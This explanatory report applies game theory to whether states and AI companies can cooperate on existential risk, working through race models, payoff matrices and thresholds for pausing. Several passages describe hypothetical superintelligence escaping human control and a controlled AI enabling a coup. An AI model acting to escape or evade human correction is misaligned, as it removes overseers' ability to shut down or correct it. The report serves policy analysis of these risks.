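# Why States and AI Companies May or May Not Cooperate on Existential Risk

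## The actors, the risk and the games used to describe them

Cooperation on existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) means that rival governments and companies agree to develop the most capable AI systems more slowly, or more safely, than each would if acting only in its own interest. The United States and China have no such binding agreement, although many of the people who would have to make one describe the danger in stark terms. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, warned in a 38-page essay that superhuman AI could do civilization-level damage unless people intervene quickly and well, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that on 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence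 a thousand times more capable than people. Anthropic and Meta are still training more capable models. The VOA article also reports that President Donald Trump said of the technology that "we have to watch it", and that the United States opposes any global regulation that would control or stifle it.

Some of the speakers may be insincere, which would explain this. But sincere people would behave in much the same way if each believed that stopping alone would change little except who builds advanced AI first. Amodei made this argument in a passage that opens Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's, because after that the Chinese projects would pull ahead. On this view, how cautious an actor can be depends on who its rivals are and how close behind they are.

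### Who decides

The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI build the most capable models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, found that American developers had built every model at the frontier of its capability index from 2023 to at least the end of 2025. The main Chinese developers are the large technology companies Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and younger firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (now Z.ai). El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have backed some form of slowdown, but that neither the American nor the Chinese government seems willing to pursue one.

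The best Chinese models score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. A US government assessment of one model is consistent with that gap. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, about level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December. These comparisons use public release dates, but American companies often keep their strongest models in-house for months, so the real lead is probably longer, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* The lead may also be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported in late November that new American limits on renting chips to Chinese firms and better defences against copying American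 models were holding Chinese developers back.

The two governments could bind the companies on their own territory, but they know less about the technology than the companies do. A government that wanted to limit its companies would have to depend on the companies themselves for much of what it knew about them. Chatham House, the London policy institute, argues that outside China's state-directed laboratories, private companies make the most important decisions about AI, and that regulators lack the computing power, the staff and often the legal authority to examine models themselves. When Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it committed £100 million over two years, which Chatham House estimates is less than the major private laboratories spend in a week.

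Other states matter because they make or host AI hardware. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the machines that make the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the chips that the American firm Nvidia designs, and Chinese developers have rented a great deal of computing power in data centres in Malaysia and Singapore. These states therefore have more influence than their own AI industries would give them. When Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began to require export permits. Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80 per cent, according to 80,000 Hours. Most other countries depend on the United States or China for access to the technology, so they have little desire for strict rules and little power to impose them.

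### What the risk is

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's control over its own future. A disaster that killed millions of people and wrecked several economies might well count as the civilization-level damage in Amodei's warning, but it would not be existential, because the survivors could rebuild and write the treaty they had failed to write before. After an existential catastrophe, nobody could do either. Public statements about AI often fail to distinguish these two kinds of disaster, so people who appear to agree about "catastrophic risk" may have quite different events in mind.

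Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions in ways people can no longer correct. If a system ignores its instructions for an afternoon and an engineer then shuts it down, the engineer has kept control. Loss of control becomes existential when people cannot shut down, retrain or outmanoeuvre a system, or a great many systems together. People could also lose control without an AI rebellion. Wang's essay objects to a "handover" of society to AI, and people could bring that about themselves by delegating one decision after another until they had no practical way to take any of them back.

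Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. It matters here because the usual safeguards assume that the people in charge can understand what a system is doing and stop it, and this is less likely to hold the more the system's abilities exceed theirs. Since September 2026 the US government has used "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general. Berkowitz (2026) reported one example, the announcement of a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. An official who speaks of managing super intelligence may therefore mean chatbots and military software that already exist. This report uses the term in its narrower sense.

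### What the parties could agree on

Some forms of cooperation demand much more than others, and sharing information demands the least. Before Trump's November meeting with Xi Jinping, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that dialogue between the two governments would let them exchange good practice in testing advanced models and warn each other directly of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. A country can do both without giving up any of its lead if it withholds details that would help a rival build better models.

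Common safety standards go further because they require developers to do things they might not otherwise do, such as run the same tests before release or block the same dangerous requests. Developers' current practices differ. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions at a much higher rate than the American models it tested. GLM-5.2 is also an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters, run it privately and get around any safeguards Z.ai built in. A standard that American companies could meet by filtering requests on their own servers would do little to prevent misuse of a model that users can run on their own hardware.

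Pacing means developing AI no faster than safety measures can keep up. ChinaTalk's examples are limits on how much computing power a company may use and on its use of AI to automate AI research. The article distinguishes pacing from a rule that companies hold back finished models for longer testing. Such a rule protects the public from an unsafe release, but the company's engineers can meanwhile use the unreleased model to build the next one, so capabilities grow as before.

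A moratorium, or pause, halts some kind of AI development for a fixed time or until the parties meet a condition. Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress in November to pause advanced AI development and to ban superintelligence. A ban, unlike a pause, need not end. An act of Congress would bind only developers under American jurisdiction. Pacing and moratoria create the sharpest conflict of interest, because a party that keeps its word can fall behind one that does not.

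### Payoff matrices and Nash equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its simplest tool is the payoff matrix, a table that lists one party's options down the side and the other's across the top. Each cell shows what that outcome is worth to each party. In the matrices below, developers A and B each choose whether to pace or to race. Racing means developing AI as fast as possible and accepting the added risk. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

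A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices from which no party can gain by changing its own choice alone. A cell is an equilibrium if A would not do better by switching rows while B stays put, and B would not do better by switching columns while A stays put. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome for anyone.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately and offer each a lighter sentence for informing on the other.

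| Prisoner's dilemma | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by pacing and 2 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B, so both race and each gets 2, when each would have got 3 if both had paced. Better communication alone does not help, because a developer who fully believes its rival's promise to pace still gains by racing. Cooperation requires a change in the payoffs. With these numbers, any penalty for racing larger than one point would make pacing the better choice whatever the other side did.

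The stag hunt is named after a story by Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone.

| Stag hunt | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

This game has two equilibria. When both developers pace or both race, neither gains by switching alone. A's best choice therefore depends on the probability *p* that it assigns to B pacing. Pacing is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so pacing is better only when *p* is above one half. The threshold rises as being left behind gets worse. If the payoff for pacing alone is −2 instead of 1, A needs to be more than 80 per cent sure that B will pace. Two developers who both want the same agreement can therefore fail to reach it because they aren't confident enough that the other will pace.

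Chicken is the contest in which two drivers head straight at each other and the first to swerve loses face.

| Chicken | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A races | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Here a race between the two is the worst outcome for both, even worse than losing to the rival. Each side's best choice still depends on what the other will do. If B is sure to race, A should slow down, but if B is sure to slow down, A should race. When each side settles on one course, the outcome is stable only if one races and the other slows down, and each wants to be the one that races. Both therefore have a reason to appear stubborn, for example by publicly vowing never to accept limits, and if both make that vow and keep it, they end up racing. Cooperation would hold only if racing past a rival who has slowed down became worth less than slowing down together.

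The prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken differ only in how each party ranks four outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, winning alone is best, followed by both slowing down, then both racing, and finally losing to a rival. The stag hunt swaps the first two, and chicken swaps the last two. Much of the disagreement over whether states and companies can cooperate on AI is about how they rank these outcomes, and they may rank them differently. If A sees a prisoner's dilemma and B sees a stag hunt, A will race whatever B does, and B will race too once it realises this.

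### Externalities and public goods

Economists reach a similar conclusion through the idea of an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision. Suppose finishing a model a few months early is worth 10 to its developer, but the haste adds an expected harm of 100 to the world, of which 2 falls on the developer and its owners. The developer gains 8, while the world as a whole, including the developer, loses 90. This holds even for a disaster that would kill everyone, including the owners, if they weigh the gain against only their own lives and fortunes. Safety is also a public good. Everyone benefits when a catastrophe is prevented, including those who did nothing to prevent it, so each party has some reason to leave the expense to others. Safety may also depend on whoever takes the least care, much as the lowest stretch of a dyke determines whether the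 town floods. In that case, one company's caution does little good while a competitor cuts corners. Within a country, the usual remedy is a law or tax that makes the developer bear more of the cost, and the same law can supply the penalty needed to resolve a prisoner's dilemma between two domestic companies, but there is no authority above Washington and Beijing to do the same for them.

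## Why competition leads rivals to accept more risk

A developer has to divide its engineers' time and computing power between making a system more capable and finding out whether it is safe. Without rivals, it would only have to decide how much danger it was willing to accept. Competition adds another concern, because each month of testing makes it more likely that somebody else finishes first. This gives the developer more reason to test less and accept more risk.

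The atomic bomb is the standard historical example. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans and destroy all complex life. His calculations turned out to be flawed, but some of his colleagues were still worried when they went ahead with the first test in 1945. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) attributes the American decision to build the bomb partly to fear that Nazi Germany was building one too. But competition can't be the whole explanation, since *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) notes that the project went on taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

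### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this trade of safety for speed, and later researchers have extended the model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, *c*, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

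Dropping all precautions adds one point to a team's score, so *μ* measures how much capability counts compared with recklessness. If *μ* is 2, the most capable team possible starts two points ahead of the weakest, which can close half that gap by dropping all its precautions. If *μ* is close to 0, the outcome depends almost entirely on recklessness, and in the only equilibrium no team takes any precautions.

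Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who builds the AI, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. They leave out values above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Despite its name, *e* measures only the winner's advantage, which is how much better off the first team to build the AI is than its rival if no catastrophe occurs. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that *e* can also be large because losing would leave a state insecure, so two governments that bore each other no ill will could still have a high *e*.

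Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the best team leads the second-best by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can stay behind and hope the leader's AI works, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the second team. Or it can cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which puts its score above the leader's. It then wins, and its AI works with a probability of almost *s* − Δ. Overtaking is the better choice if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if its lead is larger than *e*.

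With a lead of 0.4 and *e* at 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and runs a 60 per cent risk of disaster. If it chose 0.6 instead, the second team could cut its own safety level to just under 0.2 and win. The second team would then have nearly a one-in-five chance of success, whereas it gets nothing if its rival wins. If *e* is only 0.5, losing matters less, so the second team has less reason to gamble. The leader can then raise its safety level to 0.8, which reduces the risk to 20 per cent. Amodei's view that a developer can be only as cautious as its lead allows corresponds to the case where *e* is 1. When *e* is lower, the leader can be more cautious than that.

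Armstrong and colleagues compare this case of public information with two others. Under private information each team knows only its own capability, and under no information it doesn't know even that. With *μ* at 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have:

| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
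| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Under public information, adding teams makes the race more dangerous because it shrinks the leader's average lead over the next team. That lead is *μ*/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of teams, so going from two teams to five halves both the lead (from 0.67 to 0.33 when *μ* = 2) and the leader's room for caution.

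Knowledge adds to the danger because teams can tell when cutting corners would help them win. If a team knows nothing about its position, cutting corners makes every win more dangerous but helps only in the few cases where a little more speed would change a loss into a win. Once teams know their own capability, weak teams take more risks while strong ones stay careful, so a disaster is likely only if every team is weak. When all capabilities are public, even a strong leader has to cut corners if a rival is close behind.

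There are exceptions. Public information can be safer than private when *μ* and *e* are both low. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the risk is 67 per cent under public information and 78 per cent under private. Under private information, extra teams can also reduce the risk slightly if ability matters a great deal, because a weak team is then less likely to win.

### Safety research and knowledge of rivals

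Each team chooses only once in Armstrong and colleagues' model, whereas Stafford and colleagues model a race that unfolds over time. Two states learn about a dangerous military technology in three steps, and in each period a state can wait or deploy any version it knows how to build. A more powerful version is more likely to win the race but also to cause a disaster that harms both states. The danger disappears at the third step, so each state has a reason to wait as long as it thinks the other will not deploy first.

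They find that making the technology safer can make a disaster more likely. In one worked example, a state leads by one step and the enmity is 0.3. If the most powerful version available has less than about a 17 per cent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, both states always deploy it. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the state that is behind holds back, and above about 20 per cent the leader does too. Reducing the danger from just above 20 per cent to just below 17 would therefore raise the overall risk, because both states would start deploying the technology, a response economists call risk compensation.

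Stafford and colleagues chose the numbers behind these thresholds for illustration, so the thresholds are not estimates for AI. The result also has a limit, because any further gain in safety reduces the risk once both states deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage. High enmity makes such deployment more likely. Better safety techniques should therefore help if AI developers already build and use the strongest models they can, and are more likely to backfire if they lead a developer that has been holding back to go ahead.

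Stafford and colleagues also disagree with the earlier model about close races. When capabilities are public, Armstrong and colleagues find that small leads are the most dangerous. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader if enmity is high and the state that is behind still has a fair chance of winning by cutting corners. Such a state has little to gain from patience, and the leader may then take more risk to finish before its rival causes a disaster. The models disagree because Armstrong and colleagues always give victory to the highest score, so a leader can leave its rival no chance of winning, while Stafford and colleagues give a reckless laggard some chance whatever the leader does. Under Stafford and colleagues' assumptions, export controls that pushed China further behind could make it more reckless, unless they left it so far behind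 that it gave up.

Emery-Xu and colleagues keep Armstrong and colleagues' scoring but add luck. A number they call decisiveness determines how much a higher score improves a state's chance of winning. A lead of 0.2 gives a state a 55 per cent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, 73 per cent when it is 5, and 98 per cent when it is 20. As decisiveness grows without limit, the model approaches the original one.

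This changes how information affects risk. Ignorance of everyone's capability, including one's own, is still at least as safe as private knowledge. But public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high, above about 6 in one set of simulations with enmity at 0.9. When states can see each other's progress, some discover that they are far apart and relax, while others discover that they are close and start to cut corners. If luck plays a large part, cutting corners helps little, so the first effect outweighs the second. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness helps early in a technology's development and becomes dangerous near the end, when everyone knows what remains to be done.

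Their historical evidence is weaker than their mathematics. They argue that the United States rushed to build intercontinental missiles in the late 1950s because it wrongly believed that the Soviet Union already had hundreds, and that openness might have prevented the rush. By 1961 the United States knew that it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Yet it had more than 1,000 by 1965. It must have built most of them after discovering its mistake, so the mistake explains only the start of the build-up.

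AI developers disclose only part of their progress, so their situation falls between private and public information. These results are not evidence against inspections that check whether a rival is keeping an agreement, because the models don't include agreements.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's experiments, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. Each state then takes less care, because its caution slows it down just as much, while a careless rival can undo part of the safety benefit. Several AI companies are experimenting with powerful models at the same time, so this version probably describes them better than one in which only the winner can cause a disaster.

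### The RAND model of the United States and China

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research institute RAND, models when two countries would race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one country builds AGI and receives *A*, while the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger. Countries moving at the same pace are equally likely to win, but a country that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates wins with probability *x*, which is less than one half.

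Acceleration improves a country's chance of winning by 0.5 − *x*, whatever its rival does. The expected gain, which will be *G* from here on, is therefore (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If *G* is larger than *c*, accelerating is better against either choice, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.25, then *G* is 20. One country's expected payoffs are:

| | Rival stays at baseline | Rival accelerates |
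|---|---|---|
| Baseline, when *c* = 10 | 60 | 30 |
| Accelerate, when *c* = 10 | 70 | 50 |
| Baseline, when *c* = 30 | 60 | 10 |
| Accelerate, when *c* = 30 | 50 | 30 |

If the loss *c* is 10, the country accelerates whatever its rival does. If *c* is 30, the country prefers the baseline as long as its rival does too, so the game is a stag hunt. The country should then keep to the baseline if it thinks its rival will do the same with a probability above *G*/*c*, which is two thirds here.

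Mutual racing remains an equilibrium however large *c* becomes, because a single racer is assumed to bring the full danger on both countries. A country that joins a rival already racing therefore adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second racer might increase the danger. If it added more than 20 to the cost in this example, a country would do better to slow down when its rival raced.

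Their repeated version allows for the fact that countries can revise their choices until AGI arrives. In each round there is a probability *r* that it does, and the game then ends. Until then, each country earns interim returns from its less advanced systems. Let *S* be the return per round to each country if both stay at the baseline, *R* the return if both race, and *L* the return to a country that races alone. If the countries must choose one pace and stick to it, cooperation is an equilibrium when

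*r*/(1 − *r*) × (*G* − *c*) < *S* − *L*.

When *G* is larger than *c*, this requires a country to earn more per round by cooperating than by racing alone. That seems doubtful in a business where better models attract more customers.

Cooperation is easier if countries can respond to each other. Under what game theorists call a grim trigger strategy, both stay at the baseline until one accelerates, and then both race for good. Cooperation survives when

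*c* + (*S* − *R*)(1 − *r*)/*r* > *rG* + (1 − *r*)(*L* − *R*).

The left side is what a country loses by breaking the arrangement, including the better returns it would have had in later rounds. The right side is what it gains in the round when it does so. Suppose that *G* is 20 and *c* is 10, as in the prisoner's dilemma above, and that *S* is 5, *R* is 3 and *L* is 8. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, the left side is 28 and the right side 6.5, so cooperation holds easily. If the chance is 50 per cent, the left side falls to 12 and the right side rises to 12.5, so cooperation breaks down. The threat of a future race deters less when there may be few rounds left, so this kind of cooperation is weakest when AGI seems close. This cooperation also depends on each country noticing when the other accelerates.

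*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), another RAND paper, adds the option of sabotage. In Root's one-shot game, the United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but each chooses to sabotage the other. Repeated play makes the rivalry worse in his model, as do pre-emptive strikes and the prospect of "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible. Abraham and colleagues found that repetition could support cooperation, so its effect also depends on what rivals can do to each other in the meantime. Root does find that cooperation could become possible once he includes existential and other risks that accumulate during the race.

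### One winner, a fixed prize and parties of one mind

All these models have a single winner. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives the main reason to expect one. Once AI systems can do AI research, a small lead could widen quickly, and the leader could use it to obstruct its rivals and build up overwhelming military power. The incentive to race shrinks if followers can catch up. In the RAND example, raising the value of second place from 20 to 80 reduces *G* from 20 to 5, and a shared cost of 10 is then enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Chinese developers have so far trailed American ones without being shut out, which suggests that coming second is bearable today, but this is weak evidence about what would happen after AI had automated AI research.

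The models also assume that the prize has a fixed size, although cooperation might make it larger. *Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) describes developers who pool their knowledge, including their work on safety. The pool becomes more valuable as more of them contribute, so under some conditions developers do better by sharing than by working alone. However, Young only sketches the proof, and it relies on a theorem for games in which everyone can see what everyone else does, whereas elsewhere he assumes that an audit misses one violation in five. *The IAEA Solution*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a more modest exchange, in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard gives up one kind of technology in return. This bargain can sometimes enforce itself, but it requires the leader to hand over knowledge that a rival could use.

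Sarah Kreps argues, in a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), that faster development of AGI could make relations between rival powers more stable, contrary to the common assumption that haste increases the danger. But Abraham and colleagues mention that the faster developer could lose its lead if minor accidents provoked a public backlash.

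The RAND model treats each country as one decision-maker that directs its companies, but several American companies are racing one another as well as China. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's caution depends on its distance from the next team, whatever that team's nationality. If another American company is right behind the leader, a long lead over China does not allow it to slow down. A law that held all American developers to the same pace could allow the leader to slow down without China's consent, until the nearest Chinese developer became the next team.

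## How a catastrophe that would strike everyone changes the choice

In most arms races, the danger comes from the other side's weapons. But a superintelligence that escaped human control could harm the people who built it as much as anyone else. That would be a shared catastrophe, one that strikes every party, including the one that caused it. The main argument for optimism about cooperation starts from this possibility. If racing is likely enough to destroy the racer, even a government that cares only about its own survival has a reason to hold back, as long as it expects its rival to hold back too.

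In Abraham and colleagues' model, a large enough shared loss turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. But they combine the probability and severity of a catastrophe in a single number. Separating the two shows how likely a catastrophe has to be before restraint is the better choice.

### A worked example

This example uses illustrative numbers. Two states each choose whether to pause or to race to superintelligence. Winning is worth 1 to a state and losing is worth 0. If both pause, each gets 0.5. If at least one races, a catastrophe happens with probability *p* and is worth −4 to each state. Without a catastrophe, a state that races alone always wins, and two racing states are equally likely to win.

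A state that races while its rival pauses therefore has an expected payoff of (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−4), which is 1 − 5*p*. The state that pauses has an expected payoff of −4*p*. If both race, each has an expected payoff of 0.5(1 − *p*) − 4*p*, or 0.5 − 4.5*p*.

| One state's expected payoff | *p* = 5% | *p* = 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It races alone | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Both race | 0.275 | −0.175 |
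| It pauses alone | −0.2 | −0.6 |

When the risk is 5 per cent, racing is better whatever the rival does, so the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. When it is 15 per cent, the game becomes a stag hunt. A state does better to pause if its rival pauses, because racing alone is now worth only 0.25, but if the rival races, racing is still less bad than pausing.

The change happens where racing alone is worth exactly as much as pausing together. If a catastrophe is worth −*C*, a lone racer expects 1 − *p*(1 + *C*). Setting that equal to 0.5 gives

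*p* = 1/(2(1 + *C*)).

The threshold is 10 per cent when *C* is 4, 25 per cent when *C* is 1, and 0.5 per cent when *C* is 99.

Above the threshold, each state still has to judge whether the other will pause. Let *q* be the probability that it does. At 15 per cent risk, pausing is worth 0.5*q* − 0.6(1 − *q*) and racing is worth 0.25*q* − 0.175(1 − *q*), so pausing is better only if *q* is above about 63 per cent. In general, *q* must exceed (1 − *p*)/(*p*(1 + 2*C*)). With *C* at 4, that is 44 per cent when the risk is 20 per cent and 26 per cent when it is 30 per cent. In this example, a greater danger also means that each state can be less confident that the other will pause and still do better by pausing.

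The August 2026 blog post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes the same case against a writer who had declared, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." It measures every payoff from a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. The risk above which restraint is the best reply to restraint then depends only on the ratio of the harm from a catastrophe to the benefit of victory. If the two are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent. It falls to 10 per cent if the harm is nine times the benefit, and to 1 per cent if it is 99 times. The worked example fits this rule, because a catastrophe lies 4.5 below the mutual pause and victory 0.5 above it, which is a ratio of nine.

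### When a second racer adds to the danger

So far, as in the main version of Abraham and colleagues' model, two racers have been no more dangerous than one. Suppose instead that a lone racer causes a catastrophe with probability *p* and two racers cause one with a higher probability, *r*. A state whose rival races expects −*Cp* if it pauses and 0.5(1 − *r*) − *Cr* if it joins in. Pausing is better when

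*C*(*r* − *p*) > (1 − *r*)/2.

The left side is the extra damage the second racer expects to cause itself, and the right side is its chance of winning safely. With *C* at 4 and *p* at 15 per cent, the inequality holds when *r* exceeds about 24 per cent. If *r* is 30 per cent, joining the race is worth −0.85 and staying out −0.6. Pausing is then best whatever the rival does, so neither state has to trust the other.

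Whether *r* is that high depends on how the two projects' failures are related. If each had an independent 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one did would be about 28 per cent, which is high enough. But projects that use similar methods may well fail for the same reason, which would bring *r* close to *p*. The first superintelligence might also prevent a second, in which case only the winner's precautions would matter. But competition raises *r* by making each developer less careful.

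States may still race even when a second racer would add more danger. If *p* is 5 per cent and *r* is 20 per cent, joining a race is worth −0.4 and staying out is worth −0.2, so a state should stay out if its rival is determined to race. But racing alone is worth 0.75, which is more than a mutual pause, so the game is chicken.

### A leader and a laggard

The two states in these examples are equally capable. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, a preprint that has not been through peer review, let one be ahead. Their model has four variables:

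- the capability gap, Δ, between the frontrunner and the laggard
- the winner's advantage, *W*, which runs from 0 to 1 and makes a safe loss worth 1 − *W*, compared with 1 for a safe win
- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*
- technological uncertainty, σ

In Roussel and colleagues' equations, σ measures how much luck determines which of two states builds superintelligence. They describe it as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in the equations one of the states always does. σ is the inverse of what Emery-Xu and colleagues call decisiveness.

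In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that races has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, while a state that pauses has no chance of causing one. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's precautions affect the risk. A pausing state can still win, so "pausing" here means developing superintelligence with full precautions, which is closer to pacing than to a moratorium.

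Racing adds 0.15 to a state's score. If the states are equally capable and σ is 0.1, this raises a lone racer's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. A frontrunner that leads by 0.2 gains less, because its chance rises from 88 to 97 per cent. Racing can raise the laggard's chance from 12 to 38 per cent.

Roussel and colleagues call the four possible situations "worlds". In Safe Harmony both states pause. In Preemption both race. In Trust, which is a stag hunt, both pausing and both racing are stable. In Subversion the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. Their formulas give these ranges of *C* when *W* is 1 and σ is 0.1:

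| Stable outcome | Equal capability | Gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | *C* below 8.9 | *C* below 1.4 |
| Only the laggard races | Never | *C* between 1.4 and 3.6 |
| Both pause | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 3.6 |

A narrow gap favours racing because either state could win by cutting corners or lose by being careful. Equally capable states can stay stuck in a race even when they rate a catastrophe eight times as bad as winning is good. A frontrunner with a lead of 0.2 stops racing at a much lower rating, because it will probably win anyway. But a wide gap makes the laggard harder to restrain. The laggard endangers itself only if it wins, which seldom happens, so *C* has to reach 3.6 before it prefers to pause alongside a careful leader.

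These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. For equally capable states, reducing *W* to 0.7 lowers the value of *C* at which a mutual pause becomes stable from 1.6 to 0.8. If racing carried a 5 per cent risk instead of 15, that value would rise to 2.9. With *C* at 4 and a 15 per cent risk, the formulas imply that each of two equally capable states needs to be only about 31 per cent sure that the other will pause, compared with 63 per cent in the worked example. The figure is lower because a state that pauses alone in Roussel and colleagues' model still has an 18 per cent chance of winning.

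Their assumption that a pause removes all danger strengthens the case for restraint. If full precautions still left, say, a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, slowing down would protect a state less, and the state would have less reason to risk losing.

### Whether racing defeats its own purpose

The models take the danger of racing as given. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the two assumptions that lead people to recommend a race, and argues that the danger follows from them. The assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first.

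Katzke and Futerman expect a threat of war first. If the United States were about to gain the power to disarm China, China would have a reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before that happened. They see three ways to avoid this, each with a problem. China might not realise what was at stake, but then the United States would have no Chinese competitor to beat. The American project might stay secret, but that is unlikely because it would need enormous data centres. China might expect to win, but that requires a race so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety. This last point also counts against the argument Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made in 2024 that a "healthy lead" would let the United States use some of its advantage to make AI safe.

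If the project survived, the same assumptions would increase the danger of losing control of the AI. An AI could have a decisive advantage over every other army and AI system only if its abilities had grown very quickly, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. If its operators did keep control, they would have the same overwhelming power over their own country and could use it to stage a coup, even if the race had been meant to protect democracy from a foreign dictatorship.

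Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11 per cent likely to do the same. They argue that states need less trust as the difference between the payoffs for mutual restraint and mutual racing grows. This is often true, but the trust needed also depends on how much a state would lose by holding back alone, and that loss would be very large if its rival gained a decisive military advantage.

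Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it will lose control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States regards a Chinese victory as equally bad as losing control, it will build. To reverse that choice, an agreement would have to bring the chance of China going ahead below 10 per cent.

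In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reach a similar conclusion using a series of payoff tables. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0. They first reduce mutual racing to 1 because of its dangers, but the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. They then reduce racing alone to 3, because the winner's advantage may be smaller than people expect. Racing is now never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. The game becomes a stag hunt only when they raise mutual restraint to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation, such as joint safety research and a lower risk of war. They do not estimate how likely governments are to cooperate in this way.

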